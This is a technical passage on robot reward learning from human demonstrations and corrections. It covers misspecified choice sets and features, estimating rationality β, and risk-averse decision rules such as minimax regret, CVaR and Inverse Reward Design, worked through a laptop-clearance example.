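Freedman and colleagues measured this effect in four simulated grids with lava. They drew pairs of lists at random, one for the person's real options and one for the options the robot assumed, with 24 pairs for each type of mismatch. Regret here is relative to a robot that knew the person's real options:

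| Where the best option is | How the robot's list differs | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mismatches did not change what the robot did. The large mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In these cases the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, as with the stiff shoulder, so the robot inferred nearly the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large list, which makes this less likely.

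The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists reverses the sign of the regret if the person would make the same choice from either one. The average is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely. Real blind spots are not random in this way. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they walked through lava that they could have avoided by staying away from the goal. The robot treated the safer route as one the person had considered and rejected, and its regret was 0.666.

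### Noise that grows with effort

The simplest form of the Gaussian feature model has a constant covariance N, but the variability of human movement is not constant. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) draws on earlier findings that this variability increases linearly with the size of the control signal driving the movement, so strong movements are less accurate than gentle ones.

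This affects more than the robot's confidence, because people can plan around their own noise. Suppose a wider clearance takes more effort, and the person's slips have a standard deviation of one third of the clearance they aim for. If they aim at m, the part of their expected cost that depends on m is

(m − 2w)² + m²/9,

which is lowest at m = 1.8w. A person with w = 0.75 aims for 1.35 and not 1.5. An observer who assumes constant noise infers w = 0.675, and more demonstrations do not correct the error.

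Schultheis and colleagues built a method that models effort-dependent noise and used it to infer the costs of effort, final velocity and final acceleration from simulated reaching movements. The typical error in these costs, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when they left the effort-dependent noise out of the model. Replacing that noise with constant noise of the correct average size still gave an error of 0.702, so matching the overall amount of noise is not enough to recover the costs accurately.

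The simulated movements followed the new method's own assumptions, so the comparison is better evidence of how much ignoring such noise harms the estimates than of how well the method would work on people. Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to a rhesus monkey's recorded reaches. It produced similar-looking movements, but the monkey's true costs are unknown, so the inferred costs can't be checked against them.

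### Bounds in place of a noise model

A designer who doesn't trust any noise model can instead assume bounded rationality, which requires only a tolerance on cost. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a separate tolerance, an upper limit on regret, and keep every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits.

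Suppose two people with the same w pass the laptop at 1.2 and 1.8, and the robot is given an upper limit of 0.16 on each person's regret. The first clearance allows any w from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second any w from 0.7 to 1, so w must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. With a limit of 0.09, which is each person's actual regret, only w = 0.75 fits both clearances, and with a limit of 0.04, no w does.

The method is also more cautious about systematic errors. If the only demonstrator is the person who misplaces the laptop and passes at 1.8, a limit of 0.09 leaves every w from 0.75 to 1 possible. That range includes the true value, whereas the Boltzmann posterior would become more and more certain of 0.9. But further demonstrations at 1.8 would not narrow the range.

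Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and that poor demonstrators can be enough if their mistakes differ in the right ways. They tested this in a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the common failure to use a shortcut as a preference.

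They also trained a small language model to judge sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. The model preferred the correct sequence to a slightly wrong one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy.

These gains depend on the limits the researchers supplied. A limit can exclude the true weights if it is too tight, and it excludes very little if it is too loose. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. The designer must still assume something about how badly people perform, but a single number per person is a much weaker assumption than a full noise model.

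### Fitted weights that the designers changed

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, wanted pairs of small electric vehicles to travel together so that their passengers could talk. Ten pairs of people drove such vehicles along office corridors for 409 minutes. The researchers then fitted a Boltzmann model to the drivers' choices among short candidate trajectories, with weights on features such as speed, acceleration and distance from the partner.

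On pairs not used for fitting, the driver's actual choice ranked above about 90 per cent of the candidates on average. Several weights in the final planner still differ from the fitted ones. The weights were fitted to one instant at a time, so they don't account for problems that build up over a whole run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place.

The preferred speed needed a correction for a different reason. The vehicles had a limiter at 1.24 metres per second, and the drivers often travelled at exactly that speed. Their median speeds on straight stretches suggested a preference for 1.09 metres per second, but some drivers might have gone faster without the limiter. Treating the observed speeds as free choices would assume the wrong choice set, so Morales and Ferreri set the preferred speed to the limit.

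Noise was also a poor description of the variation in spacing. The drivers alternated between riding diagonally, about 0.65 metres apart across the corridor, and riding abreast, about 1.41 metres apart. The cost function has a single preferred separation, so the planned vehicles settled between the two, at about 1.16 metres.

In simulation, the vehicles matched the drivers' speed and stayed in a good position for conversation 60 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the route and obstacles, compared with 34 to 56 per cent for the drivers. Morales and Ferreri consider the single formation acceptable because riding side by side is better for talking. They based that judgement on the vehicles' purpose and could not have inferred it from the fitted weights.

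## When the person cares about something the model lacks

Morales and Ferreri knew what their fitted weights left out and adjusted for it by hand. A robot that learns from one person at home has only its posterior over weights, which can't show that a feature is missing. Normalizing the posterior to sum to one keeps the ratios between hypotheses but discards the overall level of the likelihood, the only sign that all of them fit badly.

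Suppose someone sits beside the laptop and wants to keep the coffee away from their own body, so they always pass at a clearance of 3. The robot's model includes only the detour and closeness. It assumes β = 2 and considers w = 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally probable. After one demonstration, its probability for w = 1 is 0.92, and after three it is 0.999. But a person with w = 1 would pass at 3 or more on only 2.3 per cent of trips, and would do so three times in a row about once in 85,000 attempts. The robot becomes almost certain of w = 1 because the other two values fit the demonstrations even worse.

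*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in a simulated robot arm that infers its operator's goal and helps steer toward it. The arm's model contained two goals, and the test trajectory headed straight for a third. The probability of one of the modeled goals soon reached 1. If the arm had given help in proportion to that probability, it would have taken full control and gone to the wrong place.

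### Inferring β together with the weights

One remedy is to treat β as unknown. In the laptop example, three clearances of 3 give a best-fitting β of 0.5 if w = 1, 0.22 if w = 0.75 and 0.125 if w = 0.5, whereas clearances of 1.4 and 1.6 give a β of 50 if w = 0.75. A low β for every w suggests that the robot's features can't account for what the person is doing.

Treating β as unknown also slows the growth of false confidence. If the robot initially considers every order of magnitude of β equally likely, it gives w = 1 a probability of 0.46 after one demonstration and 0.70 after three. But that probability reaches 0.98 after ten, so the robot still has to check its estimate of β.

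*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* develops this idea for a robot arm that moves cups. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, which the researchers call its *situational confidence*. They fix θ to unit length to separate β from the scale of the weights, for the same reason that the laptop weights must add up to one.

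The robot knows three features: efficiency, measured by squared speeds along the path; distance from the table; and closeness to a laptop. For demonstrations, the calculation is simple:

1. List 19 weight vectors of unit length and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and give every combination the same prior probability.
2. Generate 1,500 trajectories by optimizing for randomly chosen weights, and use them to approximate the normalising integral.
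3. For each demonstration, multiply the probability of every combination by its Boltzmann likelihood, then rescale.

When the robot can explain a demonstration only with a β near zero, the weights θ have almost no effect on the demonstration's likelihood, so the robot's belief about θ barely changes. The researchers admit they have no theoretical justification for how they generate the 1,500 trajectories, all of which are optimized for features the robot already knows.

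The researchers recruited 12 people to guide a real seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop. They tested four scenarios:

| What the person tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high β for 10 of the 12 | Correct weights, with β around 1 |
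| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for all weights | Even more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some cases, low β for all weights in others | Low β, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Correct weights, with fairly high β |

The second row is the main success, and the third shows how the method can fail. From the new starting position, some people's paths away from their body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred a preference about the laptop.

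In the fourth scenario, the robot had a feature for "close to the table", but it didn't match what people meant by that. The feature added up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the optimal trajectory dropped straight to the table and then moved just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. A low β could still have been evidence that the feature was wrong.

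### What the effort of a correction reveals

When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the robot can also use the force of the push as evidence. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who pushes the arm away from their body and also lowers it. If the robot's model includes distance to the table but not distance to the body, the robot learns to move closer to the table. Someone who wanted that could have pushed straight down with less effort, so the extra effort suggests that the person cares about something the model lacks.

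The method models a person who trades off the cost of the corrected trajectory, θ · φ, against the effort of the push, λ|u|². Here u is the list of torques the person applies to the joints, and λ says how much they mind the effort. Searching over θ and β together would be too slow while the arm is moving, so the researchers assume that the person first chooses the feature values they want and then chooses a push that produces them. They estimate β as follows:

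1. From the push u, compute the corrected trajectory and its features.
2. Find u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same features.
3. Compare u only with other pushes that produce those features. The term θ · φ is the same for all of them and cancels, so the weights drop out of the calculation.
4. Approximate the normalising integral with a Gaussian around u*. The log-likelihood of β becomes −βλ(|u|² − |u*|²) + (k/2) log β plus a constant, where k is the number of torques in the push.
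5. Set the slope with respect to β to zero, which gives

β̂ = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)].

Suppose a push has two components, sideways and down, with λ = 1, and height is the robot's only feature. If a person pushes 3 units sideways and 1 down, |u|² = 10. A push of 1 unit straight down would have changed the height by the same amount, so |u*|² = 1 and β̂ is 0.11. If the person instead pushes 0.2 units sideways and 1 down, β̂ is 25. Both pushes change the height by the same amount, so a robot that used only the features would learn the same thing from both.

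The robot then has to decide how much to learn from the correction. The variable E is 1 if the robot's features can explain the correction and 0 if they can't. When E = 1, the corrected features follow a Boltzmann model and carry information about θ. When E = 0, they are Gaussian noise around the features of the robot's current plan.

The robot's current plan doesn't depend on the person's true weights, unlike the optimal features at the centre of Losey and O'Malley's Gaussian, so under E = 0 the observed features provide no evidence about those weights.

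To link β̂ to E, the researchers recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, and fitted one distribution of β̂ for explainable pushes and another for the rest. The resulting update is

new θ = old θ − αp(φ_corrected − φ_planned),

where α is the learning rate and p is the probability that E = 1, given β̂ and the change in the features. With p = 1 this is the perceptron update, and with p = 0 the weights stay the same. Because p itself depends on the new θ, the robot solves the equation numerically.

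One drawback of the formula is that a large enough change in a known feature makes E = 0 implausible even when β̂ is low, because a Gaussian gives very low probability to values far from its centre. For example, a robot might have one feature, a current weight of zero, a small learning rate and a Gaussian density proportional to exp(−(change)²). If β̂ alone implies a 10 per cent chance that the correction is explainable, a feature change of 1 raises that chance to 35 per cent, and a change of 2 raises it to 91 per cent. The width of the Gaussian therefore needs careful calibration, which the researchers note their method can't yet do automatically.

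### The corrections user study

The researchers first collected single pushes from another 12 people. The estimates β̂ were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature mostly gave estimates close to zero, but they still changed the known features enough to cause a lot of unintended learning.

Twelve people then took part in a study in which the robot learned live. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant used a robot with a fixed β and a robot that estimated β, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the desired trajectory in advance, so the true objective was known. They measured "regret" as the distance between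 the feature values of the desired and actual trajectories.

When the robot's model lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001) and made the weights wander less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the model included the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their reports of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

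That pattern makes sense, because ignoring a correction to the cup's angle keeps the robot from learning something false about the table but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright. The study is good evidence for this limited benefit, but weaker evidence that estimating β does no harm when the features are complete, since 12 people may be too few to detect a small harm.

### When β gives the wrong signal

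A missing feature can look like slight noise. For the person who passes the laptop at 1.3 to avoid the edge of the table, w = 0.65 fits perfectly and β is as high as the robot allows. If they also use a table whose edge is far away, and pass at 1.5 there, the best single weight is w = 0.7 and the best β is 50. That is the same β as for someone with no hidden preference who passes at 1.4 and 1.6. The first person's errors are always negative at one table and positive at the other, but β doesn't reflect this pattern because it depends only on the errors' average size.

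More flexible models make a missing feature harder to detect because they have more ways to explain any one demonstration. The researchers call this a fundamental problem and suggest collecting many varied demonstrations, since a wrong set of weights is less likely to explain all of them. A robot with thousands of adjustable parameters may therefore need far more data to detect a missing feature than one with three weights.

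A robot can also make the opposite error and discard useful demonstrations. Suppose a very clumsy person with w = 0.75 passes at 0.5 half the time and at 2.5 the other half. The best β is 0.5, the same as for the person who always passes at 3 to protect their clothes. A robot that discards demonstrations with a low β would be right to ignore those from the person protecting their clothes, but it would lose useful information from the clumsy person, whose average clearance is exactly what they want. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator heading for a known goal might seem to be doing something new. A low β could mean that a feature is missing or that the Boltzmann model is wrong for this person, and the method can't distinguish the two cases.

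### Adding the missing feature

When the robot detects a possible gap in its model, it can try to fill it. In Zurek and colleagues' system, when β is low, the robot returns control to the operator, who gives five demonstrations of the new task. The robot fits a neural network cost function to these demonstrations and adds it to its list of possible aims. In a study with 11 people, the system required less effort and led to smaller errors on unfamiliar tasks than a standard assistant that kept steering towards a known goal. After learning, it also made pouring a cup easier than with no assistance.

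Full demonstrations teach a single feature inefficiently because they also show its trade-offs with everything else. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, ask the person for *feature traces* instead. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so in any pair of states, the earlier one should have the higher value. The average trace in their tests had 39 states, which gives 741 pairs.

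The robot trains a small neural network on these pairs, with the added rule that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. It adds the trained network to its feature list with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the correction that its original features could not explain.

When an expert provided the traces, this method recovered the true reward more accurately in three tasks than a neural network trained on full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve other people taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

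The researchers told participants which features to teach, but a person who pushes a robot away at home might not know how to demonstrate what bothers them, especially something abstract like comfort. Even with the expert's traces, training on the arm's positions and orientations together produced spurious correlations, so the researchers used only one or the other for each feature.

The robot may also have the right feature in a form that doesn't work in a new environment. If it learned to avoid a laptop that never moved, it may have learned to avoid that part of the table instead. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this when a correction near a moved object gives a low β. The robot shifts both its planned trajectory and the corrected one back to where the object used to be, then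 recomputes β̂ for each feature. A high value means the feature belongs to the object, so the robot moves the feature to the object's new position. If all the values are low, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, the correction near the laptop's new position changed neither feature. After the shift, the same correction lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero, so the robot correctly moved the laptop feature. Moving an existing feature avoids filling the list with duplicates, but the evidence comes from one simulated scene. The method also assumes that people correct one feature at a time. Lourenço and colleagues leave to future work how to distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person.

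A different gap arises when the feature is on the robot's list but the person paid it little attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β and look for features whose values vary unusually widely across demonstrations. This can identify which feature needs more teaching, whereas a single β can only indicate that something is wrong. But both this paper and its follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so the robot can't measure the variance of a feature missing from that list, such as distance from the person's body.

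### Testing a feature list against a motion

A designer can also check a feature list without a model of human noise. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) measures the distance from the observed motion to the nearest motion that is optimal under some allowed weights. In the laptop example, the optimal clearances run from 0 to 2, so a clearance of 2.1 is 0.1 away and 3 is 1 away. The distance is in the same units as the motion, so a designer can compare it with the accuracy of the sensors.

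For realistic problems the exact distance is hard to compute, because a search over weights can stop at a local minimum. Any optimal motion that the search finds gives an upper bound on the distance. Bečanović and colleagues get a lower bound by solving an easier, convex version of the problem. If the lower bound is larger than the error the designer can accept, no choice of weights will make the features fit. A lower bound like this could help show whether Dahmani and colleagues' searches fitted the arm movement poorly because the list of cost terms was incomplete or because the searches failed to find the best weights.

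Bečanović and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial problems with quadratic costs. For 100 noisy points, the average lower bound was 3.78 and the true average distance was 4.09. A local search also gave 4.09. The faster method, which minimizes violations of the optimality conditions, gave solutions 6.98 away on average, so relying on its fit alone would exaggerate how much the features are at fault. The tests used no human data, and the lower bound would need further development to handle the more complicated mechanics of a real arm.

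The test can reject a feature list but can't confirm one. Adding features never increases the distance from the demonstration to the nearest optimal motion, even if the person doesn't care about those features. A list can also omit what the person cares about and still give a distance of zero, as it does for the person who passes at 1.3 because of the table's edge.

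## Choosing an action while the weights are uncertain

Even a robot with all the right features has to act before it knows the weights. After the first demonstration at the laptop, the robot's belief about w has a mean of 0.679 and a standard deviation of 0.081. It needs a *decision rule* to turn that belief into a single clearance.

### Expected cost

The most common rule picks the trajectory with the lowest average cost over the posterior. Because cost is linear in the weights, this takes one line:

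E[θ · φ(x)] = E[θ₁]φ₁(x) + E[θ₂]φ₂(x) + … = E[θ] · φ(x).

The features of a trajectory don't depend on the weights, so they come outside the average, leaving only the posterior mean of the weights. At the laptop, the robot plans as if w were exactly 0.679 and passes at 2 × 0.679 = 1.358. It would do the same whether the standard deviation were 0.01 or 0.2.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this method. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues object that the robot works out its uncertainty and then ignores it. The rule is more defensible than this suggests, because the clearance with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest expected regret. Regret subtracts the lowest possible cost under each w, which the robot's choice can't affect. The covariance would matter again if the robot could ask a question or wait before acting.

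### Worst-case cost

A more cautious robot could choose a range of plausible weights and minimize the highest cost that any of them gives. Take one standard deviation either side of the mean, so that w lies between 0.598 and 0.760. The cost at the laptop can be written as

C(d) = d² + 4w(1 − d).

At any clearance above 1, the detour feature is larger than the closeness feature, so moving weight from closeness to the detour raises the cost. The worst case is therefore the lowest closeness weight, 0.598, for which the best clearance is 1.196. Planning for this worst case moves the coffee 0.16 closer to the laptop.

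Few people would call that cautious. It happens because the rule is based on total cost, which is highest for someone who resents the detour. A "risk-seeking" robot, which plans for the most favourable weight in the range, would use w = 0.760 and pass at 1.52.

The result also depends on where zero cost lies. For a known w, subtracting a constant from every cost changes nothing. When w is unknown, the constant can differ from one w to another, and then it changes which w is the worst. Suppose the robot measures each cost relative to the cost of some baseline clearance b under the same w. The relative cost is

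d² − b² − 4w(d − b),

and the worst-case rule gives these answers:

| Baseline | Worst-case clearance |
|---|---|
| Passing directly over the laptop (b = 0) | 1.196 |
| Passing at a clearance of 2 | 1.52 |
| Any clearance from 1.196 to 1.52 | The baseline itself |
| The best clearance for each w | 1.358 |

In the third row, the robot stays at the baseline because the relative cost there is zero for every w, while any move away from it is worse for some w in the range. Whether a risk-averse robot passes nearer the laptop or further away therefore depends on the choice of zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same argument with two actions. If the features of the second action are set to zero, a worst-case robot takes that action unless the first is better under every weight in the posterior. They conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point.

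### Minimax regret and conditional value at risk

The last row of the table is *minimax regret*, which minimizes the largest regret under any plausible weight. According to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the statistician Savage originally suggested this criterion, though he didn't endorse it. It is appealing because it bounds the worst-case loss, which an average does not.

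At the laptop the regret is (d − 2w)². The best clearances for the two extreme weights are 1.196 and 1.52, and their midpoint, 1.358, keeps the regret at or below 0.026. If the robot passed at 1.196 and w were 0.760, the regret would be 0.105. Minimizing expected cost gives the same clearance as minimax regret here because the example is symmetric. At the cluttered table, where the detour counts double, minimax regret gives 1.034 and expected cost gives 1.028.

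Both worst-case rules depend heavily on where the plausible range ends. *Value at risk* replaces the range with a probability. For a tail of 5 per cent, it is the cost that the robot will exceed with a probability of 5 per cent. It takes no account of how bad things get beyond that point. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost within the tail. For a tail of probability q, it equals

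CVaR(C) = min over σ of { σ + E[max(C − σ, 0)] / q }.

With 2,000 equally likely samples from the posterior and q = 0.05, this is the average of the 100 highest costs.

If the posterior is Gaussian, the worst 5 per cent of cases at any clearance above 1 are those with the lowest w, and their average w is 0.512. Minimizing CVaR therefore gives a clearance of 1.024. Minimizing an equal mixture of expected cost and CVaR instead gives 1.191.

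| Rule | Clearance | Expected cost | Average cost of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.358 | 0.872 | 1.111 |
| Minimax regret, one standard deviation | 1.358 | 0.872 | 1.111 |
| Worst-case cost, one standard deviation | 1.196 | 0.898 | 1.029 |
| Half expected cost, half CVaR | 1.191 | 0.900 | 1.027 |
| CVaR | 1.024 | 0.984 | 0.999 |

Going from the first row to the last lowers the tail average by 0.11 and raises the expected cost by the same amount. The half-and-half rule achieves three quarters of that reduction with a quarter of the increase in expected cost. CVaR depends on the zero point too. If the robot applied CVaR to regret, it would pass at 1.358 again.

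### The scale that demonstrations do not supply

All of these rules compare costs across different hypotheses about the person, and demonstrations may not support that comparison. Suppose w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 are equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the expected-cost rule gives a clearance of 1. Tripling the cost under the second hypothesis makes its weights 0.6 on the detour and 2.4 on closeness. Someone with these weights still wants a clearance of 1.6, and the robot can't detect the change from demonstrations unless it knows β in the Boltzmann model. But the average weights become 0.7 and 1.3, so the expected-cost rule now gives a clearance of 1.3.

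Worst-case cost and minimax regret also give a clearance of 1 when both hypotheses are on the original scale. After the tripling, worst-case cost gives 1.54 and minimax regret gives 1.16.

This problem also arises in decisions under moral uncertainty, where someone gives some credence to each of several ethical theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) notes that if one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", a weighted sum gives the second theory undue influence. It adds that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may have no common scale. Two hypotheses about how much a person minds a detour are much more alike, but the robot still has to put them on a common scale.

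The usual solution is to normalise the weights. The example above hides how much the choice matters, because 0.2 and 0.8 mirror each other. If w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the expected-cost rule gives a different clearance for each normalisation:

| What is the same under both hypotheses | Clearance |
|---|---|
| The sum of the weights | 1.40 |
| The length of the weight vector | 1.35 |
| The weight on the detour | 1.67 |
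| The weight on closeness | 1.29 |
| The cost of the person's own best clearance | 1.59 |
| The gap between the best and worst clearances from 0 to 2 | 1.19 |

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses both of the first two normalisations in a method that learns how people want a heart transplant system to balance its goals. For one person's weights, switching between them doesn't change any preference between outcomes, but it can when several sets of weights are averaged. The fifth normalisation resembles the one in *MORAL* (2022), which divides each learned reward by the return of the policy trained on it. *MORAL* does this to stop a single answer from eliminating much of the posterior.

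Some normalisations work measurably better than others. *STARC* (2023) tests how well the distance between two reward functions tracks the regret from using one in place of the other. In one set of comparisons, the correlation ran from slightly below zero to 0.63, depending on the normalisation and the measure of distance.

Each row of the table corresponds to a different assumption about the person. If their dislike of detours is known and only their worry about the laptop is uncertain, the detour weight should stay fixed and the right answer is 1.67. If their concern for the laptop is well known but they may or may not be in a hurry, the answer is 1.29. Watching the person choose clearances can't show which assumption is true, though knowing something about their circumstances might. Fixing β in the Boltzmann model is also an assumption about the person, since it treats more consistent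 demonstrations as a sign of stronger preferences.

The way the weights are scaled affects the chosen clearance less as the posterior narrows. If w is equally likely to be 0.598 or 0.760, fixing the detour weight instead of their sum changes the clearance only from 1.358 to 1.40.

### Averaging over every reward that fits

The choice of scale becomes more important when the robot has no list of features. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers a robot that knows exactly what the person does in one environment and has to act in another. Every pair of state and action has its own reward, so an unlimited set of reward functions fits the behaviour. The paper sorts existing methods into three groups: those that pick any reward that fits, those that plan for the worst case among the rewards that fit, and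 those that average over them. Averaging again reduces to planning with a single reward function, the *centroid* of the set.

The set has no bounds, so an average over all of it doesn't exist. Requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1, as Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior does, fixes this, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments it makes one policy more likely to be optimal than another before anyone has seen a demonstration. They propose limiting the value of states and actions instead, with limits chosen so that every policy starts out equally likely to be optimal in the environment where the demonstrations take place.

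If the person acts optimally and always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to any other in the states they visited. If they follow a Boltzmann rule with an entropy bonus, the centroid's reward for an action is the logarithm of how often they take it.

This average of all the explanations is close to one of the absurd explanations of the person who always passes at 1.5, that they dislike doing anything other than what they do, and it leads the robot to behave in much the same way. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, the new environment reversed the direction of every movement. The robot's policy was similar to one designed to visit the same states and take the same actions as often as the person had. So a robot that assumes as little as possible about rewards comes close to imitating the person, and the benefit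 of inferring weights comes mainly from knowing the features.

### Losey and O'Malley's cautious robot

Losey and O'Malley use their filter's covariance to plan cautiously after the corrections have stopped. For k weights, the robot builds 2k + 1 weight vectors: the mean θ̂, and the mean plus and minus each column of the matrix square root of P. With one weight, these are 0.598, 0.679 and 0.760. The robot then looks for the trajectory with the lowest worst-case cost over these vectors.

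Real arms make this hard. A trajectory optimizer can already get stuck at a local minimum, and putting a second optimization inside the first makes that more likely. Losey and O'Malley therefore reverse the order:

1. For each weight vector, find the best trajectory and its cost.
2. Pick the vector whose best cost is highest.
3. Carry out the best trajectory for that vector.

In the laptop example the best costs are 0.962, 0.872 and 0.730, so the robot picks w = 0.598 and passes at 1.196, the same answer as before. The two orders don't always agree. If the only candidates were w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, the original rule would pass at 1, and the cost would never exceed 1. The reversed rule finds a best cost of 0.64 for both candidates, so it picks one of them arbitrarily, and the cost is 2.08 if the other is true. It can't choose a compromise between them because it only considers trajectories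 that are optimal for one of its vectors. Adding the mean, w = 0.5, as a candidate helps here because it has the highest best cost, and planning for it gives a clearance of 1.

In simulation, Losey and O'Malley's risk-averse robot behaved almost like a risk-neutral one when the covariance was small. As the covariance grew, it interacted less with both the laptop and the table. When it was confident about the laptop but not about the table, it avoided crossing the table. That looks prudent, whereas the worst-case robot in our laptop example moves closer to the laptop it might damage. The difference comes from where the features are zero. If a feature is zero when the robot doesn't interact with the table, staying away makes that feature's uncertain weight irrelevant. In our example, staying farther from the laptop requires a longer detour, whose weight is just as uncertain, so more clearance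 reduces the effect of one uncertain weight but increases the effect of the other.

These simulations are example trajectories. They show that the rule changes what the robot does, but not that the change would lower a person's costs.

### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, a reward function that a designer writes for a robot and tests in a few training environments. They treat this function, the *proxy*, as an observation of what the designer wants, made with those environments in mind. They assume the designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better it makes the robot behave in those environments, judged by what the designer actually wants.

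Suppose the training maps contain grass, dirt and a target but no lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior leaves that weight almost as uncertain as before training. A robot that takes the proxy literally drives through lava if that route is shorter, while a robot that plans for the worst weights in its posterior goes round.

In one of the two approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot computes the average features of the behavior the proxy would produce in training, then updates its beliefs as if a person had given β demonstrations with those average features.

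A robot planning for the worst case can pick one worst weight vector for the whole trajectory or a separate one for each step, which is more conservative. In one comparison of several worst-case planning methods, picking a separate vector for each step was substantially more robust. The proposed explanation is that the robot represents its posterior with a limited number of samples, and a single sample is unlikely to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

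They also compared three zero points:

- The features of the starting state. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is.
- The average features that the proxy produced in training. An uncertain robot then tries to reproduce those.
- A normalising constant for each weight vector, which corrects for how much reward is available overall.

The second worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the training and test maps were so similar that the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had used before. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

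In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector. It received only 50 numbers for each square of the map, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's proxy was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. Lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The cautious robot still avoided it, because weights that would penalise lava fitted the proxy as well as weights that wouldn't. When the designer instead trained a classifier and attached rewards to its output, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier had to assign lava to one of the familiar terrains and sometimes labelled it as a target.

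A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will easily avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

### Terrain that no one demonstrated

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to driving demonstrations, but fixes the weights before the robot sets out, so the robot plans with only one set. Each terrain gets a reward weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, so three terrains give 64 combinations. The robot computes the posterior probability of each combination, then measures the entropy of the posterior for each terrain's weight on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entropy is above a threshold, the robot uses the lowest weight in the posterior range for that terrain. Otherwise it uses the mean.

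A person drove a simulated vehicle almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass and no mud. The vehicle then had to cross three areas that did contain mud, five times each. These are the average shares of each journey that it spent in mud, with the average path lengths in brackets:

| Method | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, uniform prior | 21% (336) | 0% (436) | 0% (455) |
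| Cautious, informed prior | 6% (343) | 0% (431) | 0% (493) |
| Maximum entropy | 31% (327) | 17% (267) | 90% (465) |

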